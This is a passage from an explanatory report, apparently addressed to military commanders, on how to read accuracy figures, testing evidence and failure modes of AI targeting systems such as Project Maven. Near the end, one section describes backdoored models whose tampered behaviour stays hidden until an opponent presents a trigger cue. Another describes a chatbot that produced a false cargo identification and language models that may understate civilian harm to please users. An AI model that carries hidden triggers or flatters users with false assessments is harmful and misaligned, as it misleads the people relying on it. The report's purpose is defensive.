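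In 2021 the US Air Force had a much worse result with an experimental target-recognition program. It had learned to find one surface-to-surface missile at a time, using a sensor with a slanted view. The Air Force then tried it on the output of a different sensor, which was searching for several missiles from almost directly overhead. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a Defense One article, quotes Major General Daniel Simpson, who called the program "confidently wrong". It was right perhaps 25 per cent of the time, but its confidence score was 90 per cent. An officer who took that score literally would have expected ten errors in 100 detections and got about 75.

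Whitworth said that Maven gives the person with authority to strike levels of confidence. "High confidence" could mean a raw score, a score that testers have checked against results, or the opinion of an analyst with thirty years' experience. These are not interchangeable, so that person should ask which one it is.

### An object is not yet a target

The example so far has treated every military vehicle as a lawful target. Real detectors mostly identify types of object, such as trucks. Suppose a model's "pickup" label is right 98 times in 100, and fighters use one in ten of the pickups in the district. If the commander knows nothing else about a vehicle labelled "pickup", the chance that fighters are using it is just under 10 per cent. Improving the model from 98 to 100 per cent would raise that chance only to 10 per cent.

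The harder question is whether something is a combatant or a noncombatant, which Whitworth calls by its legal term, distinction. He explains positive identification as telling the decision-maker how confident the analysts are about the answer. It may take a radio intercept, hours of watching or a source on the ground. Images help even less with software such as Israel's Lavender, which marked people as suspected militants, because images don't show whether someone belongs to an armed group.

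A 2019 strike in Syria shows that correctly detecting a vehicle does not establish who is in it. During the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the village of Barisha, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, recounts what a survivor named Barakat told the American broadcaster NPR. He said that he and two friends were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press, and that the attack killed both friends and blew off his right arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

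If testers had scored that night as a vehicle-detection test, they would have marked Maven correct and the human observers wrong. No vehicle detector could have determined who was in the vehicle, which is still in dispute seven years later.

The same gap exists for buildings. On the first day of the 2026 war with Iran, an American missile hit an elementary school in Minab and killed at least 168 people, according to UN and Iranian officials. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) notes that the building had once been inside a Revolutionary Guard compound. Whether Maven had any part in choosing the target was unresolved when the article was written. Even a perfect building detector would have correctly marked the school as a building, without showing whether it was a military target.

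### Averages

An overall figure also depends on what the testers put in the test. A test might contain 800 pictures of tanks, 150 of trucks and 50 of ambulances. If the model correctly labels 97 per cent of the tanks, 80 per cent of the trucks and 30 per cent of the ambulances, its overall accuracy is 91 per cent. If it mislabelled every ambulance, the figure would still be nearly 90 per cent.

A commander fighting near a hospital needs the ambulance figure and a breakdown of what the model labelled the other 35 ambulances, because labelling an ambulance "military truck" could kill people, while "unknown" is a nuisance. Testers normally have a full table of true types against assigned labels, which would show this. Even the 30 per cent is a rough estimate, though, because the test included only 50 ambulances.

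Averages also hide the effect of conditions, as the best-known public figures for Maven show. The figures come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. Livingstone's article, as carried by Air Force Times, gives the rate of correct identification as roughly 60 per cent for Maven overall, 84 per cent for human analysts, and under 30 per cent for Maven in adverse conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility.

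The 60 per cent figure is hard to use without knowing what share of the test images were taken in bad weather. Suppose the lower figure, for bad weather, is exactly 30 per cent. If a third of the images were taken in bad weather, Maven was right about 75 per cent of the time in good weather. If only a tenth were, it was right about 63 per cent of the time in good weather. A commander under clear skies would want to know which figure applies, and one in a snowstorm should not use the 60 per cent figure.

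Accuracy also depends on the enemy's behaviour. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Livingstone that automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets at the front because they are camouflaged. He thinks it works well in massive offensives, where the targets are out in the open. This is a manufacturer's experience, not a controlled test, but he has little reason to understate what the technology can do.

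### Compared with which humans?

At 84 per cent against 60, the analysts may well have been clearly better on any image they had time to study, but analysts don't have time to study most images. In 2022 the chief technology officer of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of the company's imagery.

If both percentages are recall, which the published summary doesn't specify, and the analysts can look at only a tenth of the images, they will find about 8 of every 100 objects. The software, which processes every image, will find 60. It may also produce a great many false marks, so recall alone can't show whether it is the better choice. But for much of this work, realistically, nobody would look at the images without the software.

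People who do look also miss things. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, describes a live American raid early in Maven's history in which an algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom all the human screeners had missed. At that time, more than half of Maven's detections were wrong. A tool that produces many false detections can still help a commander decide where to point a camera, but using it to decide where to drop a bomb can be dangerous.

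In a fair comparison, the analysts and the software look for the same objects in the same images, with realistic time limits and a realistic proportion of targets. An analyst who knows that half the test images contain a tank will look harder than one in the tenth hour of a shift who hasn't seen a tank all week.

The commander will usually rely on people and software together, so that combination needs its own test. Suppose a reviewer examines the 67 vehicles marked in the first district, correctly rejects 40 of the 49 civilian ones and mistakenly rejects one of the 18 military ones. Precision rises from 27 to 65 per cent, while recall falls from 90 to 85 per cent. But one officer in Manson's book described agreeing with the algorithm in a "rapid staccato" of acceptances, and a reviewer who worked like that would leave precision at 27 per cent.

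### Older and newer figures for Maven

Little has been published about Maven's accuracy, and the available figures don't all measure the same thing. In December 2017, a week into combat trials in the Middle East, the first algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 per cent accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. Kraus reports that the project sent algorithms to Somalia the same month, where special operators found the software useless and disconnected it. It became more useful later, though most of its detections in this period were wrong.

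An accuracy of 80 per cent and a majority of wrong detections can both be true. The detector in the first district is 95 per cent accurate, yet 73 per cent of its marks are wrong. The first two figures also come from different places, and people probably counted differently.

Figures like these also go out of date quickly, because the models change. According to Manson, Maven's algorithms weren't adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks when Russia invaded in 2022, and the Americans had engineers retrain them overnight. A test result applies only to the version of the model that was tested, so last month's figure may be too high or too low for a model that has since been retrained. The 60 per cent figure dates from 2024, and today's detectors may be far better.

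Officials have more recently claimed improvement, but without giving a comparable percentage. In May 2025 Whitworth said that the delay between an object's appearance and its detection as a potential target had fallen by 80 per cent, partly because of work on the models (Defense One, 2025), but this figure measures speed rather than accuracy. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, an undated web page, credits Maven with improving models until they "meet or exceed" human performance in detection, classification and tracking. If that holds generally, it reverses the 2024 comparison. The page gives no numbers or test conditions, so a commander can't tell whether it holds for camouflaged launchers in the rain.

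Higher speed makes the missing figures more important. Maven could handle about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 afterwards, according to Manson's account in GZERO Media (2026). If one in ten were wrong at both speeds, the errors would rise from 100 a day to 500. Manson also warns that the ability to cross-check is eroding as the process speeds up. If so, people would catch fewer of those errors.

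Shabibi looks at civilian harm instead, and finds no evidence that introducing Maven in Somalia reduced it; harm there increased. This is a reason to doubt claims that AI has made strikes more precise, but it is weak evidence about the algorithms themselves, because the number of strikes they assisted is classified and harm also depends on how many strikes a force carries out and where.

The Pentagon may have performance figures for its AI systems, but not in a form that a commander can compare. Kuntz (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence And War*, found no indication of department-wide metrics that could inform decisions in the field or the command centre, although individual programmes sometimes have excellent ones. One programme might report recall and another accuracy, each on its own test images, so an officer could not use those figures to choose between their products.

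The NGA has begun to standardise this for models that analyse imagery. According to MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says*, by 2025 it had written formal evaluation criteria and a standard model card (a short document on what a model is for and how it performs), and had accredited two models. Whitworth described the scheme at the Council on Foreign Relations as having four levels, which a model moves up through in turn. The first covers documentation, staff training and how the staff trained the model. The second adds the training data. Evaluators compare the model's outputs with its inputs only at the third. An officer who hears that a model is accredited should therefore ask at what level, since a model could pass the first two before anyone in the scheme had checked how often it was right.

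## How far do test results hold in the place of use?

An accuracy figure describes one version of a model in one set of conditions, and the commander usually plans to use the weapon in different conditions. According to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), traditional comprehensive testing is "no longer feasible" for many AI components. Their outputs are hard to predict and can change with small changes in the input, and developers change the software often, so even professional testers have trouble generalising from particular tests. A commander can at least find out which conditions the tests covered and how many trials each figure is based on.

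### From stored images to the field

The first tests use images that the developers held back from training, because a model can do well on images it was trained on just by memorising them. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) distinguishes four sets of data. Developers train the model on the first and use the second to adjust the training. Developers and testers both use the third to measure the finished model. Testers keep the fourth, the independent test set, away from the developers. It must include both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of example.

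The first three sets may all come from the same source. If that source was six flights over one desert range, a high score shows only that the model could probably cope with a seventh flight there. Even that conclusion can be wrong if someone shuffled the video frames before dividing them into sets. A drone camera may take 30 frames a second, so almost the same picture of the same truck will be in both the training set and the test set.

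Tests on stored images are fast. The US National Academies' report on Air Force testing, *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), describes a Project Maven contractor that cut the time needed to evaluate a model from months to hours. The study committee also found that such evaluation tools, mostly built for computer vision, checked a model's accuracy in isolation and did not yet fully cover the larger system around it.

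In simulation, engineers run the weapon's software in a computer-generated world. They can lower the sun a little at a time until the detector stops finding launchers, or stage attacks too dangerous to try on a range. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), whose office oversees realistic weapons testing, considers some simulation unavoidable. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) calls live testing across all combat scenarios "simply not feasible".

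However, a simulator contains only what its builders put into it. If they modelled every tarpaulin as flat, but real crews drape theirs over branches, a hundred thousand simulated attacks will all repeat that mistake. Testers therefore have to compare the simulator's predictions with live trials. They also need good information about the enemy, which is often missing. According to DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources*, recent electronic-warfare programmes for ships had only two threat models that the intelligence agencies had validated.

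In developmental trials, engineers check whether the real hardware meets the contract and the technical specification. They also find problems that tests on stored images would miss, such as a shaking camera or a lagging radio link. But the operators often know the system well, and the targets are placed according to the test plan.

Operational tests come closest to showing how the system will perform in the place of use. Ordinary users carry out a realistic mission, ideally against people playing an enemy trying to defeat the system. Under the Department of Defense manual, testers also check whether users can predict what the system will do and notice when it behaves unexpectedly. A detector that did better than another on stored images may do worse in an operational test, for example because it produces more marks than the operator can check. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) similarly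 warns that technical measures may not correlate directly with operational performance.

These tests are expensive, so there are few trials, and the mock enemy has only the equipment the range can supply. DOT&E lists realistic camouflage and decoys among American ranges' needs.

Traditionally, a weapon had to pass developmental testing before operational testing began. The National Academies committee found no clear line between the two for AI, because developers keep retraining the models, and DOT&E now wants to greatly reduce or even eliminate the separation. This may well reveal faults earlier, when they are cheaper to fix. It could also make it harder to tell whether the contractor's engineers or soldiers were operating the weapon when a test result was recorded, so a commander should ask.

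Monitoring after fielding is the only stage that involves the actual place, users and enemy, but it finds some errors only after they have killed someone. Forces also often don't learn what was really there. They may never find out who was in a vehicle they struck, as in Barisha, and they rarely hear about the launchers the software failed to mark.

### What sixty clean trials prove

Suppose a munition completes 60 trials without an error. If its true error rate is 1 in 20, it has a 95 per cent chance of completing any one trial without an error, and a 0.95^60, or about 4.6 per cent, chance of completing all 60. That is unlikely but possible, so the clean record does not rule out an error rate near 5 per cent.

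To find the limit for any number of trials n, testers look for the error rate p at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the real error rate were above this limit, fewer than one series of tests in 20 would come out clean. Statisticians call it the 95 per cent upper limit. The exact values are:

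| Independent trials, no errors | 95% upper limit on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The real error rate may be far below the limit, or even zero, but the test can't show that. A single error changes the 3 to about 4.7, which raises the limit for 60 trials to nearly 8 per cent. A commander should therefore ask whether the testers left out any trials as "unrepresentative".

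The trials also have to test for the error that worries the commander. Sixty trials with a real launcher in view measure how often the munition misses launchers, not how often it would attack a logging truck. To measure that, testers have to show it trucks, and 60 trucks is a small sample. Even if the munition attacked none of them, its false-positive rate could be nearly as high as in the drone search that wrongly marked 49 civilian vehicles.

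The number of trials needed grows quickly if a commander wants separate evidence for each combination of conditions. Four kinds of terrain, two seasons and two sensors make 16 combinations. Showing an error rate below 1 per cent in each would take about 4,800 error-free trials in total. Testers can manage with far fewer by varying several conditions at once, so that one trial in a snowy forest provides evidence about both snow and forest. DOT&E advocates this kind of statistical design. It needs fewer trials because it assumes that the conditions combine in a fairly simple way. If snow is harmless on open ground but hides the outline of a launcher among trees, a design with too few snowy-forest trials could miss the problem.

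### Why one site in one week counts for less

The rule of 3/n assumes that the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't help predict the result of another. Ten seconds of video at 30 frames a second contains 300 images, but if they all show the same truck from the same side, they are much closer to one trial than to 300.

Trials at one site in one week have a milder form of this problem. They share the light, the soil, the vehicles and usually the operators. If dry weather suits the detector, it will do well all week. A common rough correction is:

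effective number of trials = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of trials in each group, and r measures how alike the results within a group are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than results from different groups, and 1 if they are identical. Suppose a team runs 300 trials without an error, 60 at each of five sites, and r is 0.1. The effective number of trials is 300 / 6.9, or about 43, and the upper limit on the error rate is about 7 per cent instead of 1 per cent. If r is 1, the effective number is five, one for each site.

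When a test produces no errors, testers can't estimate r from the results and have to borrow a value from similar tests or make an educated guess. Running 20 trials at each of 15 sites is usually better than running 60 at each of five. But even tests at 15 sites can't show what will happen at a site unlike any of them.

### When the planned use differs from the tests

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use. It can be sudden, as when a force moves from desert to forest, or so gradual that nobody notices. National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), another chapter of the Air Force study, lists dirt building up on a sensor, slow changes in the landscape, and updates to the sensor's software as causes. A model trained without data from below-freezing weather will not be accurate in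 such weather. Models can't reliably detect that their input is unfamiliar, so their confidence scores may stay high.

Kuntz describes how a change in conditions might make a model less accurate in a war. An army trains a model to find Russian forces in a wooded region, using pictures taken during Russian exercises there in winter. The invasion comes in spring, when the trees have leaves and the tanks are under high-quality camouflage, so the model may no longer be accurate enough to help with targeting.

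In another of Kuntz's examples, a model correctly recognises Russian tanks, but friendly forces on the same battlefield are using them too. No test on pictures of tanks would reveal this problem, but an officer who knew which armies were in the area could quickly spot it.

The commander's staff can look for such differences by comparing the operating envelope with the planned use, one condition at a time. For the launcher-hunting munition, the comparison might look like this:

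| Condition | In the tests | In the planned use | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrain | Desert, open farmland | Forest with clearings | Weak |
| Season | June to September | November, some snow | None |
| Sensor | Daylight camera | Same camera, newer software | Unclear |
| Altitude | Up to 1,000 metres | 2,000 metres, to avoid air defences | None |
| Target types | Two launcher models, parked | The same two, some moving | Partial |
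| Civilian patterns | A few parked cars | Logging trucks, farm machinery, buses | Weak |
| Enemy countermeasures | Nets | Nets, decoys, jamming | Partial |

Some of these differences matter more than they seem to. If the camera is twice as far from the launcher and has the same lens, a launcher that filled 30 by 15 pixels shrinks to about 15 by 8, leaving the model with roughly a quarter as many pixels. Differences in civilian patterns are easy to overlook because a test range normally has no ordinary civilian traffic. Combinations of conditions also matter, since a weapon that has passed tests in snow by day and on dry ground at night may never have flown over snow at night.

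Where the test report gives separate results for different conditions, the staff can recalculate the overall recall, the share of launchers the munition finds, for the planned use. Suppose the munition found the launcher in 95 per cent of 400 trials on open ground and 70 per cent of 60 trials at the forest edge, which gives an overall recall of 92 per cent. Testers ran no trials with launchers under nets. The intelligence staff expect 50 per cent of the enemy's launchers to be in the open, 30 per cent at the forest edge and 20 per cent under nets. The first two groups contribute 47.5 and 21 percentage points to recall. The third could contribute anything from 0 to 20, because the munition's recall under nets is unknown. If the two measured figures hold in the planned use, recall there will be between about 69 and 89 per cent, which is below the reported 92 per cent even in the best case.

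The commander can then use the weapon only in conditions where the evidence is good, or try to get more. A unit could fly the same camera and software, without a warhead, past vehicles that people on the ground have already identified. If the software falsely marked none of 60 civilian vehicles on different roads and days, the rough upper limit on its rate of false marks in that area would be 5 per cent. This trial is small, but it may be more relevant than one with 300 vehicles in a desert.

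### Can anyone predict the accuracy?

Kuntz separates two questions that people tend to confuse when they talk about "accuracy". Soldiers in the field need to know whether an algorithm will be right in a particular battle on a particular day. A headquarters that authorises an operation in advance needs to know whether an algorithm that worked before will also work in a future battle whose details are not yet clear. Kuntz calls this robustness. Kuntz argues that the Pentagon lacks the tools to predict either and, until it has them, should not use AI for sensitive purposes, such as identifying targets in a network that also fires weapons.

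Kuntz sees training models on several kinds of sensor data at once as part of the solution. A vehicle that has the shape, heat and metal content of a Russian tank probably is one, even in an unfamiliar landscape. But Kuntz adds that nobody has yet systematically shown that this makes algorithms robust enough. Kuntz also wants fighting units to judge for themselves whether an algorithm's assumptions fit the mission, instead of leaving this entirely to the test organisations.

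Six months before Kuntz's report, the Department of Defense manual had already told testers to define what counts as adequate testing, and suggested measuring how closely the test data resemble the real operating environment. But such a measure does not by itself predict an error rate, and the manual's guidance doesn't show that anybody has a good measure. Kuntz's argument rests largely on the absence of public evidence, so classified tools could weaken it. Public evidence is thin, and CSIS's *The Pentagon's AI Problem Isn't Algorithms, It's Evaluation* describes proper benchmarking studies for national security as "few and far between".

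### What self-driving cars can teach

Self-driving car companies have dealt with distribution shift for years, mainly by continually collecting data from the road. The National Academies committee describes a cycle in which cars record sensor data, and some save only the moments when the software's choice differs from the driver's, since these are the most useful. Trained staff label the recordings, engineers retrain the model and test it in simulation, and the new version goes back to the cars. Some of this account comes from Nvidia, which sells hardware for such work, and the committee noted that commercial testing was still developing.

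The 3/n rule shows why self-driving car companies need so much data. American roads have a little more than one death per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate was no higher, a self-driving fleet would need to drive 250 to 300 million miles without a death. Cars can build this record in ordinary traffic, but a loitering munition destroys itself when it attacks, and its camera may send back nothing useful.

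Many commercial systems are also designed for a constant, fast data connection, which forces often lack in wartime. The committee knew of no off-the-shelf product that met the Air Force's needs, and judged that in 2023 the Air Force was not prepared for this kind of continuous updating.

Decision-support software could save every case in which an analyst rejects its mark, a practice that would be easy to copy from the car companies. Testers could then look for patterns, such as repeated rejections of marks on logging trucks. This would work only if the analysts really check the marks.

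### Fewer people to check the tests

In the United States, the armed services carry out most operational tests themselves. DOT&E reviews the plans and results of the more important programmes and reports to the defense secretary and Congress. Its independence matters because a programme's own staff have reasons to want a good result.

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the Pentagon's testing office from 94 people to 46, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that authorised civilian positions had fallen from 89 to 30 within a month, then recovered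 to 45 by January 2026. The group responsible for land warfare had shrunk from 19 positions to five. The office oversaw 265 programmes in the 2024 fiscal year and 173 in 2025.

Staff who assess individual programmes told GAO that they now had more to cover, some in fields they didn't know well. They saw a greater risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented operational shortfalls. They also feared that the services could avoid some tests by using a faster purchasing route, the middle tier of acquisition. Their office had just lost much of its staff, which may have influenced their views, and the audit did not count faulty weapons that the office had missed. But they are the people who do the checking, and GAO itself concluded that the cuts had reduced the office's capacity for oversight.

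The Pentagon has published little to counter this. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the testing office had missed a deadline to tell Congress how the reorganisation had affected testing. That August, critics in Congress complained in a letter to Hegseth, published by Senator Warren's office (2026), that they had still received no analysis to justify the cuts. The testing office plans to study the effects of the cuts. DOT&E writes that measuring the performance and risk of AI-enabled systems takes expertise in software integration and data analysis. A commander who receives a new weapon should ask whether anyone outside the programme has examined its tests.

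### When an update voids the evidence

Retraining can change every adjustable value in a model at once, so the same adjustment can improve one behavior and worsen another. Suppose a munition made no errors in 300 independent trials with logging trucks, and engineers then retrain it on thousands of snow scenes. It may now find more launchers in winter but also mistake more trucks for launchers. The 300 trials tested only the old version. Engineers can run the new version on the stored images within hours, but they can't replay the live trials in which soldiers reacted to what the old version showed them.

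Test results can also stop applying even when nobody has retrained the model. New camera software may sharpen images in a way that was absent from the model's training and test data. Engineers may compress the model to fit a smaller processor, which can slightly alter its outputs. The Department of Defense manual tells testers to consider the effects of compression and to identify which measures they will have to repeat when a system gets new sensors or data.

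For systems that can lead directly to lethal effects, the National Academies committee agreed with DOT&E that testers should run an operational test before forces receive any substantive update. The test could be short and partly simulated, with its extent depending on how much had changed. This seems reasonable, but someone has to decide what "substantive" means, and delay can also do harm. When engineers retrained Maven's algorithms overnight for Ukraine, a test lasting several weeks would have left users with models that couldn't recognize snow or tanks. A force in that position could test the new version on stored images, then at first use it only to suggest where analysts should look.

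Under the manual, the programme manager, who is in charge of developing and supporting the system, sets the criteria that trigger new tests after fielding. The service's test agency runs those tests. DOT&E has to approve exceptions for programmes on its oversight list. The commander who will use the weapon has no formal part in this, and the programme manager also has a schedule and a budget to protect.

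These rules have gaps and may soon change. The manual does not cover generative AI, so it sets no procedure for the language models in Maven. According to GAO, the Pentagon planned as of March 2026 to revise its weapons-testing policies by the end of the year. In January, the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, sent its senior leaders and combatant commanders an AI strategy that pushes for speed. War on the Rocks reports that the strategy created a board that can waive testing requirements not set by statute, and that it requires the department to adopt frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, within 30 days of their release.

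A commander may find that the software has changed since the last briefing and that nobody has repeated the tests. The unit should know the version number of the model in its weapons and of the one in the test report. If they differ, the commander needs to hear from the programme office what changed, which tests its staff repeated, and whether the unit can go back to the older version in the meantime.

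## How do these weapons fail, and what would a commander notice?

When a drone loses its video link, the failure is visible: the operator's screen goes black and headquarters knows within seconds. But the model on the same drone can fail silently. If it starts labelling logging trucks as launchers, the screen still shows the usual boxes and scores.

Silent failures matter more to a commander than visible ones because they give no reason to stop. After a visible failure, the staff can switch to artillery or send another drone, and they mostly just lose time. A silent fault keeps doing damage until someone finds evidence of it elsewhere. If it causes three wrong attacks a day and the unit learns of them after ten days, the unit has already made 30. Missed targets are even harder to notice, since a screen with no targets marked looks the same whether the woods are empty or the model can't recognise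 what is in them.

A failure that the operator notices can also lead to one that goes unnoticed. According to DroneXL's *Ukraine's AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025), drones need onboard AI most when electronic warfare has cut the connection to their operators. The operator can see that the link has failed, but can't see which vehicle the drone then targets.

### Unfamiliar inputs

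A model still produces an answer when a scene is unlike anything in its training images. Sometimes the box around an object flickers or its label changes as the drone gets closer, and an attentive operator might notice, but a wrong label that stays steady gives no such warning. The likely results are missed launchers and attacks on objects that the developers never thought to include in the training images.

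*Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested eight families of ready-made detectors, all trained on civilian pictures, on 3,316 frames of military footage from France and Norway. Detectors were scored on average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 per cent and combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of real objects found, across a range of thresholds. Its stricter form also rewards boxes that fit the objects closely. No detector scored above 10 per cent on small objects seen from the air. "Small" meant an area below 32 by 32 pixels, which would include a launcher that covers 30 by 15.

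The result makes the detectors look worse than they are. Some lost points because their box left out a tank's gun barrel, which hardly matters to someone who only needs to know that a tank is there. A weapon maker would also train on military images, as the researchers recommend. But extra training can improve detection on one kind of view and worsen it on another. After training on drone footage of Chinese cities, the detector that did best overall improved from 18.7 to 25.8 per cent on aerial views, by the looser measure, but fell from 29.7 to 21.9 per cent on views from the ground.

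Buying the detector with the best test score, or the largest one, doesn't solve this either. *SULAND v2* (2026) compared landmine detectors and found that their ranking changed in unfamiliar conditions, and that larger models did not consistently keep more of their accuracy. The safest fallback is to use the weapon only in conditions where there is test evidence, and to have a person identify anything outside them.

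### Degraded sensors

Fog, dirt, damage and jamming all reduce what the sensor can pick up. For radar, *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) lists grainy noise, hidden objects and electronic jamming among the disturbances that recognition software has to withstand. An operator who is looking at the picture is more likely to notice this failure than most others, but an analyst who sees only a list of detections can't see that the picture is degraded.

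*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that bad weather also persists for minutes and may be rare in the data that engineers use to set a detector's threshold. Suppose they choose a threshold at which the detector misses 10 per cent of launchers overall, and 5 per cent of the test images are foggy. The detector could reach 10 per cent by missing about 5 per cent of launchers in clear weather and all of them in fog, and it would then find none during an entire foggy morning.

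CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* gives the range of automatic target recognition in Ukraine as up to 2 kilometres in optimal conditions, but an average of 1 kilometre in combat. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian AI drones claim 80% hit rate* (2025) quotes a Ukrainian drone commander whose unit had tried AI lock-on "a couple of times". He said it worked only on targets that stood out clearly from the background, and he disputed the developers' claim that it beat human pilots. Two or so trials are weak evidence, but they are a good reason to plan with the combat range. If the image is poor, the unit can wait, move closer or use a sensor that the weather affects less.

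### Old or wrong reference data

Targeting software relies on maps, lists of protected sites and records of what each building is for. If a record is out of date, the force can attack the wrong target even if the model recognises the building correctly. Buildings change use, as the school in Minab had. Training data can also become outdated. Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management*, warn that faulty, old or meaningless data can make an AI system ineffective.

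The staff can't see the error on the screen unless the software displays the date of each record. A label reading "headquarters" looks the same whether an analyst wrote it last week or ten years ago. Checking a second database doesn't help if somebody copied it from the first. The staff need a recent image or a source on the ground, and without either they should treat the record as a reason to look again.

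### Deception by an opponent

Opponents hide vehicles, build decoys and send false signals. They used these methods against human observers long before AI, but a model can fail to recognise a vehicle that a person would easily identify.

In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) adapted a detector to 15 types of military vehicle with 360 pictures, none of which showed camouflage. It scored 86.6 on vehicles without camouflage and 56.8 on camouflaged ones, on a scale like the one Liezenga and colleagues used. On vehicles camouflaged with branches and other foliage, it scored 54.1. The pictures were mostly close-ups from the ground in which the vehicles remained clearly visible, so the detector's main difficulty was naming the type. An operator would still see a box around a vehicle, but with the wrong name on it. The test included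 the Russian T-90 tank and the American M1A2, and confusing the two could lead to an attack on a friendly tank.

The researchers then used image-generating AI to add artificial camouflage to some of the training pictures. This raised the score to 69.9 without making the detector worse on uncovered vehicles. Even pasting black bars over the pictures raised it to 62.6. Developers can therefore repair part of a weakness once they know about it, although the test used only one detector and 303 camouflaged images. CSIS credits AI software in Ukraine with recognizing some decoys and camouflage that deceive the human eye, so a person does not always do better than the software. Comparing heat, movement and radio signals with the picture makes deception harder, because the opponent has to fake several things at once.

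### Tampering with data or software

Someone with access to the training data, the model or its updates can alter how the weapon behaves. The change may make the weapon generally worse, which tests can reveal, or it may stay hidden until a particular cue appears. The National Academies committee considered it infeasible to test for every possible cue, so a tampered model could pass its tests and then fail when an opponent chooses to present the cue.

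It is unclear how likely this is. Rosen and Anderson-Samways note in *AI Decision Support Systems* that researchers have observed hidden behaviour of this kind in experiments, and that it can survive standard safety measures. The National Academies committee found that much of the published research on attacks assumes unrestricted access to the model, which ordinary security should prevent. But it warned that an attack developed on an easily available model may work on a protected one.

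A commander has almost no chance of noticing tampering by watching the weapon. The unit can check that the weapon's software exactly matches the approved copy, which would catch changes made after approval but not earlier ones. If anyone suspects tampering, the unit should stop using that version, because watching the weapon more closely won't reveal the cue that triggers the tampered behavior.

### Gradual loss of performance

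An unchanged model can perform worse over time as the conditions it is used in gradually move away from those in its training data, which is called distribution shift. CSIS writes that target-recognition models in Ukraine need continuous updates with real data as opponents refine their ways of evading them. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn of similar drift that operators cannot detect in software that advises commanders.

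Suppose a detector finds 90 per cent of launchers and loses one percentage point a week. If 20 launchers pass its camera each week, the decline causes only two or three extra misses over the first five weeks, which nobody would notice. After 20 weeks, the detector misses six launchers in 20 instead of two. The unit may attribute this to a cleverer enemy, which could be partly true.

The unit has to compare the detector's current performance with the original test, because a decline this slow won't show from one day to the next. Ideally, it would do this by regularly testing the detector on the same set of known vehicles. If performance has dropped, engineers can retrain the model, and then someone has to test the new version.

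### Unexpected interaction between systems

Two systems that work well separately can fail when used together. Cruz and colleagues, who studied air and missile defence at the US Naval Postgraduate School, describe how an AI aid could choose the wrong action when another aid disagrees with it, letting an incoming threat through. They analysed possible hazards and didn't run an experiment. Friendly forces can also suffer, as when Patriot batteries shot down allied aircraft in 2003.

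Staff can see when two systems disagree if both show their advice, but it is harder to notice when both make the same mistake. Suppose decision-support software mistakes a truck for a launcher and passes the location to a munition, whose own model also reports a launcher. The staff see two confirmations, but the second adds little evidence if the same developer trained both models on the same images. Before the operation, the commander should decide who settles disagreements and which sources count as independent. The fallback is to disconnect the systems and have a person pass information between them, which is slower.

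### Invented content from language models

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next piece of text, so it can produce a false statement as fluently as a true one. CNN's Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that this kind of software nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran.

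*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes how an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. Aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked at the underlying intelligence and called off the operation.

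The story comes from four anonymous sources, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) adds that US Central Command did not immediately comment. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, and it is unclear from the accounts whether the chatbot invented a detail or misread one. Human analysts also misidentify cargo, but here the second use of AI made the result look like any other intelligence report, which removed the signs that might have made a reader suspicious.

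Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe another risk, that such software may give users the answers they want, for example by understating the expected harm to civilians. An officer hoping for a low estimate has little reason to question one. The remedy in both cases is to trace each important claim to the original intercept, image or document, and leave out any that nobody can trace.

### When every copy makes the same mistake

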